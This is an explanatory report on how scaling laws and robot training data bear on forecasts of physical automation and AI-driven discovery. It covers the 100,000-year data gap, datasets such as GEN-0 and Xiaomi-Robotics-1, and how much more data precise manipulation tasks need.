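# What scaling trends in robotics and scientific AI imply for forecasts of physical automation and AI-driven discovery

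## What is being forecast, and how do scaling trends enter the forecast?

Forecasts of physical automation predict when machines will take over manual work such as warehouse picking, cleaning and construction. Forecasts of AI-driven discovery predict when AI will make science produce new knowledge and products noticeably faster. Many of these forecasts start from scaling trends, which are patterns in how AI models improve as developers give them more data and computing power. Researchers have measured these trends mostly in language models, which learn by predicting text and are used in chatbots and coding agents. There are fewer measurements for models that control robots or predict how molecules behave, and the data come from different sources, so forecasters have to judge how far the trends in language models apply to these other models.

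### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve, usually a power law, relating a model's error or success to its data, size or training compute. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training compute means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For data alone the usual form is

L(D) = A·D^(-b) + E

Here L is the loss, the model's average prediction error on examples outside its training data, and D is the amount of training data. E is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The rest of the error, A·D^(-b), shrinks as D grows. A sets its size, and b sets how fast it falls.

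The best-known values come from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind researchers described in 2022. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs behind it from a published chart and fitted the curve again. Their fit measures data in tokens, the units of text a language model reads (about three quarters of an English word each), and gives E = 1.8172, A = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. It also has a term for model size, which is negligible for a very large model. For such a model, training on a hundred billion tokens gives a loss of about 2.015, of which 0.197 is above the floor. Each tenfold increase in data cuts the part above the floor to about 43 per cent of its previous value, because 10^(-0.3658) is about 0.43. A trillion tokens therefore reduce that part to 0.085, but the total loss falls by less than 6 per cent. Increasing the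 data to ten trillion tokens lowers the loss by only another 0.048.

Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that, under this formula, halving the removable error always takes 2^(1/b) times the data. With the exponent above, that is 6.7 times. The original Chinchilla fit had b = 0.2849, which would require 11.4 times the data for each halving. Besiroglu and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to a fitting routine that stopped too early, and the Chinchilla team confirmed the fault. With b = 0.1, each halving would take about a thousand times the data.

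Adding a growth rate turns the curve into a forecast. If the supply of data doubles every year, the removable error halves every 1/b years, or every 2.7 years at the refitted Chinchilla exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) mentions using the curve both to predict performance from given inputs and to estimate the inputs that a desired performance would require. The formula is not specific to text. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) applies the same form to neural networks that approximate the quantum states of molecules.

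Extending the curve is riskier than fitting it. With very little data a model does no better than a best guess, and with a great deal its loss levels off at the floor, E, so a single exponent describes only the range in between. The floor is also hard to estimate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving E out of the fit for six Pythia language models changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3, and searched for curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. Depending on the set, the compute implied for reaching the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic curves. Language models are the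 favourable case, because scoring them takes few resources and runs are plentiful.

### How a robot model learns from recordings

Text provides training examples with almost no extra work. A language model can take any passage, predict what comes next at each point and compare its prediction with the actual words, so one passage yields many examples, as Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). A robot model typically needs a recording of a task. The most direct source is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state (chiefly its joint positions) and its actions. In training, the model receives the images and state from one moment and predicts the next actions. The training procedure compares this prediction with the recorded actions and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce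 the difference. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, write the objective as maximising the average over all recordings of

log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_t, ℓ)

Training adjusts the parameters θ so that the model π gives the highest possible probability to the recorded actions a from time t to t+H, given the observation o_t (images and joint positions) and a written instruction ℓ. Once software has turned images, words and movements into tokens, this is next-token prediction, as in language models. That is one reason to hope that robot models will scale as language models have.

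*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) gives a small example of robot training data. A cheap robot arm had to pick out a green ball placed with two red ones and drop it in a basket. Each demonstration lasted about 18 seconds and recorded video from two cameras at 30 frames a second, along with six joint positions and the commanded actions for every frame. The full dataset had 225 demonstrations, each performed by a person controlling the arm.

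A model trained by plain imitation on clumsy recordings will tend to be clumsy. In *π0.7*, a later Physical Intelligence paper, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) address this by labelling each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The labels let the model train on failed attempts and on earlier models' unsupervised runs without averaging them in with the good ones. At run time the operator asks for fast, high-quality, mistake-free behaviour.

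### The kinds of model

A robot foundation model is pretrained on broad data and then adapted to control robots. The most common design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) count a model as a VLA only if it generates the control commands directly, which excludes systems in which a language model selects from a set of predefined skills. π0.7 is a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, most of them in a component pretrained on images and text.

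A world model predicts what will happen next, often given an action. Developers can use one to train a robot or plan its actions. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes world models as a way to ground general knowledge in physically plausible predictions. The π0.7 system includes a small world model that generates pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later. The VLA then acts to bring the scene closer to those pictures.

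A specialised scientific model is trained on one kind of scientific data, such as protein structures or crystal energies, and makes one kind of prediction about nature, such as what shape a protein will fold into. Someone usually has to check that prediction. A general AI agent can read papers, write code and propose experiments in any field, but it may have no special ability to predict how a protein folds.

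### What counts as the event

"Robots will be able to clean kitchens by 2030" could mean that a robot will do it once, in front of a camera, or that robots will do it reliably in kitchens they have never encountered. It could also mean that a robot, including its upkeep and any human helper, will cost less than hiring a cleaner, or that so many robots will be at work that wages and output change across the whole economy. Forecasters who seem to disagree by decades are sometimes predicting different milestones.

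Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that π0.5 had cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, with tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. This is more than a staged demonstration, but it does not establish how often an owner would have to intervene. Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that the company's package-sorting robots run without supervision but drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps out. A business can tolerate that rate because a dropped parcel is a small loss, but no household would accept a robot that dropped boiling water as often.

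Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has scored his own dated predictions every year since 2018, thinks this confusion causes many bad forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) separates the speed of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the economy, and says people assume that all four are the same. He has also added a scoring category for achievements that look complete but depend on human helpers the companies do not disclose. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he estimates that it takes ten to twenty years to get from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, before any deployment begins. That figure is one experienced observer's judgement, and AI may shorten the time, but the four speeds are distinct even if the estimate is wrong.

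Forecasts about scientific AI can likewise concern benchmark scores, confirmed findings or products on sale. A model may score well on a benchmark by, for example, picking out stable crystals from a held-back set whose energies are already known. A finding comes when a laboratory makes a crystal the model proposed and confirms that it has the predicted properties. A battery containing the material may go on sale years later. In mathematics, a model's answer can be confirmed very quickly because a computer can check a proof. A new battery material has to be synthesized, measured and shown to last thousands of charging cycles, and a new drug has to pass trials in people, so rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how quickly either will advance.

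### From inputs to impact

The reasoning from a scaling trend to an economic forecast runs along a chain:

more inputs → lower error → useful ability → reliability → deployment → economic effect

A scaling law of the kind above covers only the first arrow. The others need separate evidence, and where researchers have tested them, they have often found a weak connection.

A model's error, or loss, reliably predicts its ability on only some tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 language tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss in only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or got worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result, that loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale and architecture as long as the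 pretraining data stay fixed. That condition is hard to meet in robotics because most plans for scaling robot models involve changing the data by adding human video, simulation or recordings from other robots.

Cowling's ball-picking arm shows how the link between lower error and better performance can fail on a real machine. More demonstrations helped, with one model going from 1 success in 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. But in a comparison of different models over 930 attempts, the model with the lowest error on held-back recordings succeeded in only 3 of 110. In nearly every attempt, its arm never left the rest position. The held-back recordings could not reveal this fault because a person had moved the arm in all of them. Small errors also compound, because each wrong movement takes the robot a little further from the situations in the recordings. The result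 shows that lower error does not prove a robot is better, but it should not carry much weight for large VLAs, because it comes from one task on one cheap arm and the models' error scores were not perfectly comparable.

A robot that can usually do each step of a task may still be unreliable at the whole task. If a chore has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 95 per cent of the time but cannot recover from a slip, it completes the chore on about 36 per cent of tries. Completion rises to 82 per cent when each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and to 98 per cent when each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. Robot operators therefore track the mean time between failures, the average operating time before a system fails or a person must step in.

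The most widely used measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. To estimate it, the evaluation organisation METR times human experts on a set of tasks, fits a curve to an agent's chance of success as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 per cent version but none at 99 per cent, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the time horizon doesn't measure how reliably a robot does physical work. A programmer can discard a failed attempt and run the agent again, but a robot that drops a glass has to deal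 with the broken glass.

Later in the chain, the constraint shifts from software to manufacturing. Developers can copy a working program at almost no cost, but somebody has to build each robot, as Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, and factories take time to build. Even a steep trend at one link is therefore not enough to predict when the next will follow. The links can overlap, though. A manufacturer may build its factory before the robots are reliable, and robots already at work collect data that feed back into the start of the chain, which is Goldberg's case for deploying limited machines early.

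The central dispute is about how long the data shortage at the start of that chain will last. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) ties the speed of future advances partly to the availability of high-quality training data, a link few roboticists would dispute. One side expects scarce data to hold back AI in physical work and laboratory science well after it has transformed language and software. The other expects video, simulation, general AI systems and data from deployed machines to make up the shortage. Speakers argued versions of both views in a debate at a 2025 robotics conference, which Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) wrote up in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake argued that larger datasets bring surprising robustness, as they had in language and vision, while Aude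 Billard replied that real-world robot data are scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Goldberg, who moderated, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and questions only how long it will take.

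## Was language unusually rich in data?

Developers trained the first large language models on text that people had already written for other purposes. Much of it was online, where a program could copy it at almost no cost. By contrast, companies that want robot recordings have to build facilities to collect, curate and annotate them, as IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* describes.

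Text also needs no labelling, because the next word serves as the prediction target. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why predicting what comes next works so much better for words than for video. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, points out that the number of possible next words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun had worked on video prediction for at least ten years, hoping it would teach a system how the world works, and was surprised when simple prediction succeeded with text instead.

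Text is also useful for training because of what it contains. Proofs, manuals and arguments record steps of human reasoning, and their writers have left out most of the incidental detail that a camera would capture. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that pretraining on language has helped with tasks as remote as robot control, theorem proving and time-series forecasting. Pretraining on images or video has usually not helped as broadly. Text is much weaker on things people seldom write down, such as how firmly to hold a wet glass.

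### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough for training, and it is adjusted upward because models can train on the same text more than once. This adjustment multiplies the stock by two to five, so there are perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

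GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the biggest models now train on tens of trillions, according to Potter. Training sets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, going from 30 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would take less than two years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the available stock of text between 2026 and 2032. They expected progress to continue after that, because developers can keep enlarging models while the data stay fixed. They calculated that developers could increase compute up to a hundredfold this way before the gains level off. Language models may therefore also run short of data, but only after training on far more than any robot model has had.

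### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known measure of the difference is Ken Goldberg's "100,000-year data gap". Using a conversion from a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robot training data must pair video with motion commands. When Goldberg wrote, the largest reported teleoperation dataset held roughly one year of such data, which many robots and operators had collected in under a year. If robots produced one year of data per calendar year, matching the vision-language model's training data would take about 100,000 years.

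The reading time is easy to check. For a training set of 15 trillion tokens, at 0.75 words a token and 240 words a minute:

15 × 10^12 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 4.7 × 10^10 minutes ≈ 89,000 years

This estimate assumes nonstop reading. A person who read for eight hours a day would need three times as long, and a training set of 30 trillion tokens would double the time again. The estimate of reading time is therefore accurate to within a small multiple.

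The collection rate is much less stable. IBM reports that one company, Scale AI, gathered more than 100,000 hours of robot data in a single year, or about 11 years of continuous recording. At that constant rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take roughly 9,000 years. If the total started at one year of data and doubled annually, it would pass 100,000 years in about 17. The 100,000-year figure is useful as a ratio between two stocks of data, but estimating when general-purpose robots will arrive also requires a forecast of how fast collection will grow.

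The figure underlies Goldberg's case for deploying limited robots early. Ambi Robotics' machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. But most of that data comes from handling parcels, and a general-purpose robot needs data from varied tasks, objects and surroundings. In an interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg still describes the data shortage as the main reason robotics has progressed so differently from chatbots.

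A blog post, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, redoes the calculation in tokens. It assumes that a robot collects one useful token per camera frame, at 10 frames a second. A robot running day and night would then need about 6,300 years to produce 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for the language model Llama 2. Allowing for idle time and unhelpful recordings raises this to 70,000 robot-years, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots. The post then assumes that simulation and human video each increase the useful data tenfold and that these gains multiply, which cuts the fleet's time to 0.7 years.

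The least certain assumption in that calculation is that each frame is worth one token. Models normally convert an image into hundreds of tokens, but the post discounts nearly all of them because successive frames look so alike. At 100 useful tokens per frame, the 6,300 years would shrink to 63.

### Reading time, bytes and learnable structure

Measuring data by reading time assumes that a minute of reading teaches as much as a minute of handling objects, and there is no particular reason to think it does. Counting bytes gives a very different result. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) compared a language model with a four-year-old child. The model had trained on 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. The child had been awake for 16,000 hours, with 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying about 10 bytes a second, or 1.1 × 10^15 bytes in total.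 By this count, the child had seen about 50 times as much data.

LeCun has since founded AMI, a company that develops world models, and has revised his numbers. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in which he put all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10^14 bytes each. The ratio of visual input to text has therefore dropped from 50 to about 1. Part of the change comes from counting more text, but the estimate for the child has also fallen to about a tenth of its 2024 value. The comparison depends heavily on assumptions about how the eye encodes a scene.

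The choice of unit matters even more for stored video. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens, which is 60 bytes at LeCun's rate of 2 bytes a token. LeCun's 2024 figure for the optic nerves is 20 million bytes a second, over 300,000 times as much. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video. In tokens, that is about 33 trillion, or a ninth of the text stock. In bytes at the optic-nerve rate, it is tens of thousands of times larger than the text stock. (The 35,000 years is probably too low, since the upload rate on LeCun's slide would add almost that much every year.)

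A model learns very little from most of those extra bytes. One frame of a video largely repeats the last, and much of what changes, such as the path of each droplet in a splash, is unpredictable. Ordinary video also contains no motor commands, so it shows a hand turning a key without recording the forces or joint movements a robot would need. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but argues that it is dense with information about how the world works, and he proposes training models to predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of its pixels. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people. They become intelligent adults with far less sensory input, which suggests that raw volume is not what matters most.

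Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, that tries to separate the useful part of a dataset from the noise. It is the amount of structure that a learner with a limited computing budget can extract from the data. Formally, they look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within that budget, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of the model, and the rest of the description counts as randomness.

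A simple estimate is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. For the scaling law L(D) = A·D^(-b) + E and a very large model, that area is

S = A·D^(1-b)·b/(1-b)

The refitted Chinchilla values imply that a trillion tokens of text contain about 9 gigabytes of learnable structure, a few per cent of the text's total information. Ten times as much text contains about 4.3 times as much structure, because later text partly repeats what the model has already learned.

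Finzi and colleagues trained small models on web text, chess games and tiny images, using the same computing budget for each. Text had the most learnable structure and images the least, although images had the most total information. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random, such as exact pixel values. Estimates based on published scaling laws also ranked language first for much larger datasets. Converting images into more compact visual codes considerably increased their measured structure, so the measure also depends on how the data are encoded.

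In a chess experiment, higher epiplexity went with better transfer. One model learned to predict a game's moves followed by the final board, and another learned from the same games with the final board first. Putting the board first produced higher epiplexity, and the model trained that way did about as well as the other on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead, a task further from its training. But Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures structure of any kind, whether or not a task needs it. A library of novels could have much higher epiplexity than a set of robot recordings and still contain little about friction.

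Direct measurements of how much data each medium needs also disagree. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained models on text and images together and found that the best amount of visual data grows as compute to the power 0.63, against 0.53 for language. With a thousand times more compute, a developer would want about 78 times as much visual data and 39 times as much text. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), which used sparse models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, found an exponent of 0.50 for vision and a very similar one for text. Architecture may explain some of the disagreement, since switching to sparse models in *Beyond Language Modeling* halved the gap between vision and language.

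None of these units can yet predict how well a robot will perform after training on a given dataset. Epiplexity is the most promising for comparing how much can be learned from different datasets, but finding out whether a robot can use that information still requires training and testing one.

### Fields with plenty of data

Several scientific fields have large datasets that do not come from text. UniProt catalogues the amino-acid sequences of known proteins, and the Protein Data Bank archives the three-dimensional structures that laboratories have solved. Open Materials 2024, a dataset from Meta, contains calculated energies for arrangements of atoms. ERA5, produced by the European weather centre, reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model.

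| Data | Approximate stock | What a model can learn to predict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | 300 trillion tokens, allowing for repetition | The next token | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Online video | At least 35,000 years on YouTube | Later frames, but no robot actions | Goldberg |
| Driving logs | Very large, mostly private | A driver's actions from sensor readings | Goldberg, on Waymo |
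| Protein sequences | Hundreds of millions | Missing parts of a sequence | UniProt |
| Solved protein structures | More than 200,000 | Shape from sequence | Protein Data Bank |
| Computed crystal energies | More than 110 million calculations | Energy from atomic arrangement | Open Materials 2024 |
| Weather records | Hourly, worldwide, since 1940 | The next state of the atmosphere | ERA5 |

The rows use different units, so their sizes cannot be ranked, but they show that "language versus everything else" is too crude a comparison. Biology alone has both abundant and scarce data, with over a thousand known protein sequences for every solved structure. Reading a sequence costs little, while solving a structure can take months of laboratory work. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its structure predictor, on both sequences and structures.

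Materials researchers can produce more training data by running more calculations, because the underlying equations are known. LeCun and Manyika discuss a similar case in cosmology, where researchers can simulate a small cube of the universe in detail, train a network on the result and apply the network at a far larger scale. Robot hands are harder to simulate because tiny errors in modeling friction or contact can change whether a glass stays in the grip. Self-driving companies get action data as a by-product of every trip, because their cars record how they moved along with what their sensors detected. No comparable fleet of robots is doing varied manual work.

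### The roboticists' debate

The *Science Robotics* debate of August 2025, written up by Amato and colleagues, was about whether robotics can follow the same path as language. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (Grassmann, 2025) notes that the speakers at the original event had been assigned their sides. Each argued that side for three minutes and then moved towards a personal view, and all six respected hybrid approaches. The line-up therefore does not show that the field is evenly split.

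In a debate, Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Animesh Garg argued that data would solve robotics. Rus said that equations work well in controlled settings but fail in messy ones, and that nobody can write down a full physical model of folding laundry. According to MIT CSAIL, her group fits volunteers with sensors while they cook to record fingertip pressure, gaze and muscle movement that ordinary video misses. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. With more demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand. Garg argued that data had given a fragmented field a common foundation. *The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, an addendum to the debate, calls data necessary but leaves open whether it will be sufficient.

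On the other side, Aude Billard argued that only data containing something new are worth collecting, so indiscriminate scaling is wasteful. Leslie Kaelbling said intelligence combines data with prior knowledge, so the question is how much of each to use. Frank Park objected to the cost of collecting demonstrations and warned that a robot that handles 99 per cent of situations can still cause a disaster in the rest.

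Billard's objection is the most relevant to the data gap. If new situations matter more than hours of data, 100,000 years of repetitive recordings would help little, and a much smaller but more varied collection might be enough. Tedrake's apple example fits both views, because the demonstrations became more varied as they became more numerous. Even the speakers who argued for data proposed changes to the approach used for language. Rus thought robots would need different model designs that require less data, and Tedrake wanted sensors for force and touch. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a commentary on the debate, concludes that data will solve robotics "eventually", and Tedrake said it may take decades.

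## How much robot data would a general-purpose manipulation model need?

A generalist manipulation policy is one model that controls a robot's arms and hands across many tasks, objects and places. Estimates of the data needed to train one range from under 100,000 hours of recordings to about a billion hours or more. Some are based on the amount of text used to train language models. Others come from extending a fitted curve to a target success rate, counting the situations a robot has to cover, or working back from what the best models can do now.

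Matching language models would take about 880 million hours of robot data, based on Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years. This estimate assumes that an hour of handling objects teaches as much as an hour of reading, and it ignores what most VLAs have already learned from text and images. It is more useful for judging the size of today's datasets than as a goal.

### How much data developers have

Robotics researcher Karl Pertsch told IBM that the field's largest research datasets held a few tens of hours of data around 2023. He helped organise Open X-Embodiment, in which 21 institutions pooled about 2,000 hours from 22 kinds of robot within a few months.

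Much larger collections followed. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*. Xiaomi gathered over 100,000 hours for the model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team assembled about 38,100 hours from public sources for the model in its *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). The start-up Generalist reported having 270,000 hours in November 2025 (*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*) and over half a million by April 2026 (*GEN-1*).

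| Model | Hours of data | Main source of the data | How the developers measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 20,000 | Teleoperation of nine kinds of two-armed robot | Real-robot success at 3,000 to 20,000 hours |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | Handheld grippers | Prediction error and real-robot success at 2,500 to 20,000 hours |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 38,100 | Public robot datasets and converted human video | Success compared with other models |
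| GEN-0 | 270,000 | Wearable devices | A fitted curve for prediction error, with separate tests of real-robot success |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | Wearable devices | Real-robot success compared with GEN-0 |

The biggest totals come from companies that mostly stopped using robots to collect the data. Teleoperation requires a robot and a person for every hour of recording. The operator often cannot feel what the robot is touching, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Xiaomi's collectors instead used handheld grippers fitted with sensors and cameras, which recorded how the grippers moved as people did the job. Labelling added little delay, because a vision-language model described every clip in the 100,000 hours in about two weeks.

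Hours are therefore not directly comparable across datasets, and the Qwen collection is an extreme case. Only 1,933 of its 38,100 hours are original human video. Software produced another 24,808 hours of synthetic robot video by replacing the hands in that footage with robot arms, repeating the process for 15 robot designs. The other 11,400 hours come from public robot datasets and include about 3,600 hours of simulation. In total, fewer than 10,000 hours record something a person or robot physically did.

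Even half a million hours of data would have to grow about 2,000-fold to reach a billion. Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours a week in late 2025, and at a constant 10,000 a week the rest would take about 1,900 years. But the company also said collection was speeding up, and 11 doublings of the total would reach a billion hours.

### Extending a curve to a target

Generalist fitted a power law to the results of GEN-0:

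L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data, D_c and α are fitted constants, and L is the model's error in predicting the next action after further training on a particular job. Generalist used this curve to estimate how well a model pretrained on a billion recorded movements would predict the next action in a clothes-handling job. The formula has no floor term, so it implies that the error would shrink to zero with unlimited data. The company gives the form of the curve but not the value of the exponent α.

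The curve covers only prediction error, so Generalist checked success separately by having evaluators compare robots without knowing which model controlled each one. Models with more pretraining completed more tasks, and the best reached 99 per cent success on some of them after training on more than 550 hours of task-specific data. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving.

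Wu and colleagues measured success directly, pretraining LingBot-VLA on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of robot data and testing it on 25 tasks with real robots. The success rate rose across that range with no sign of levelling off, but they didn't fit a formula for extrapolating to larger datasets. On a full benchmark of 100 tabletop tasks, the finished model succeeded in only about 17 per cent of trials, even after training on 130 demonstrations of each task. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 13 per cent under the same conditions.

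Xiaomi's results are the most useful for extrapolation because they give success rates at several dataset sizes. The company pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data from handheld grippers. It then trained every version on the same robot recordings, which included the four test tasks: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The tests used rooms and objects that none of the models had encountered. The model succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts without any pretraining on movements, 53 per cent with 2,500 hours, 69 per cent with 10,000 and 75 per cent with 20,000.

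The corresponding failure rates are 47, 31 and 25 per cent. A power law with an exponent of about 0.30 fits all three almost exactly, so each doubling of the data cuts failures by about a fifth. On that curve, 90 per cent success would take about 400,000 hours of data and 99 per cent about 800 million, because each tenfold cut in failures would take roughly 2,000 times as much data.

The second of those figures is close to Goldberg's 880 million, but that is a coincidence, and the extrapolation is very uncertain. Reaching 99 per cent success would take about 60 million hours if the true exponent were 0.4 and about 200 billion if it were 0.2. Three points from four tasks are too few to tell which exponent is right or whether success levels off below 99 per cent. If the curve holds, pretraining the same model on 100,000 hours should raise success to about 85 per cent, which Xiaomi could test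 with the data it already has.

Success also rose with model size, from 61 per cent at about 2 billion parameters to 79 per cent at about 10 billion, with the pretraining data fixed at 20,000 hours. A curve that varies only the data will therefore overstate the hours needed if developers also enlarge their models.

LingBot-VLA and this version of Xiaomi's model were each pretrained on about 20,000 hours of data, but LingBot-VLA succeeded in 17 per cent of trials and Xiaomi's model in 75 per cent. They were tested on different tasks, and the robots, kinds of data and later training also differed. LingBot's benchmark covers 100 varied tasks, many of which no tested model could do at all. Any estimate of the hours needed for 90 per cent success therefore depends on which tasks are tested.

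### Counting places, objects and tasks

Another approach is to ask how many situations the recordings must cover. The best-known support for it is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Fanqi Lin and colleagues, 2024). *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper as finding that a robot's performance in new places and with new objects follows a power law in the number of places and objects in its training data. Adding new places and objects helped far more than adding demonstrations in the same setting. Lin and colleagues scored real robots' performance by hand, partly because a model's prediction error was a poor guide to its success.

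The researchers then used the finding to plan their data collection. In one afternoon, four people recorded enough data for robots to succeed about 90 per cent of the time on two tasks, in new places and with new objects. That is roughly eight person-hours per task. At that rate, collecting data for a general-purpose robot to learn 10,000 tasks would take about 80,000 person-hours, if learning one task didn't help with any other.

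This is the lowest estimate, and it depends on generous assumptions. 10,000 is a guess, the tasks were simple, and a 10 per cent failure rate is too high for most work. But the general finding has held up in a more demanding setting. Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from different numbers of homes. The version trained on about 100 homes performed roughly as well in a new home as a version that had also trained on recordings from that home.

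Generalist likewise found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the volume. In one comparison, a model pretrained on two of a supplier's collections had a higher prediction error than models pretrained on either one alone, although it did better on a second measure.

How developers combine recordings can matter as much as what the recordings contain. Two robots may use different numbers to describe the same movement, and a model trained on both may learn little from either. To address this, the Qwen team described most movements as they appear to the camera and gave every robot's actions a common layout. They trained a model on 6,000 demonstrations from one robot and 130 from another, then tested the second robot on four tasks that only the first had practised in a related form. The second robot succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts, compared with 7.5 per cent when the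 team used the same demonstrations without the common layout.

### Precision is a separate requirement

A robot needs more than data from many kitchens to learn to fit a plug into a tight socket. Xu and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, measured how much more data a robot needs as a task leaves less room for error. They used a simulated arm and three tasks: pushing a square peg into a hole, stacking thin blocks and rolling a ball through a target. They did more than 100 training runs with the same learning method, varying the tolerance, which in the peg task is the gap between the peg and the hole.

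At any one tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. The exponent shrank as the gap narrowed. Halving the failures took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations with a 10 mm gap, 7 times as many with a 5 mm gap and almost 40 times as many with a 4 mm gap. Xu and colleagues summarise the pattern in a second formula, for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a given success rate:

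log N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the tolerance in millimetres, and m and n are fitted constants that depend on the task and the success rate. The constant c is the finest tolerance the whole system can reach. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows even faster because the formula gives only its logarithm. For the peg task c was 2.35 mm. The fitted values are consistent with base-2 logarithms, which give these requirements:

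| Gap between peg and hole | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

These fits are based on training sets of about 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the largest numbers are long extrapolations. Still, it is fairly clear that smaller gaps require more data. Going from 50 to 90 per cent success takes about five times as many demonstrations with a 10 mm gap and about 160 times as many with a 5 mm gap. With a 2 mm gap, which is smaller than c, no amount of data would be enough according to the formula.

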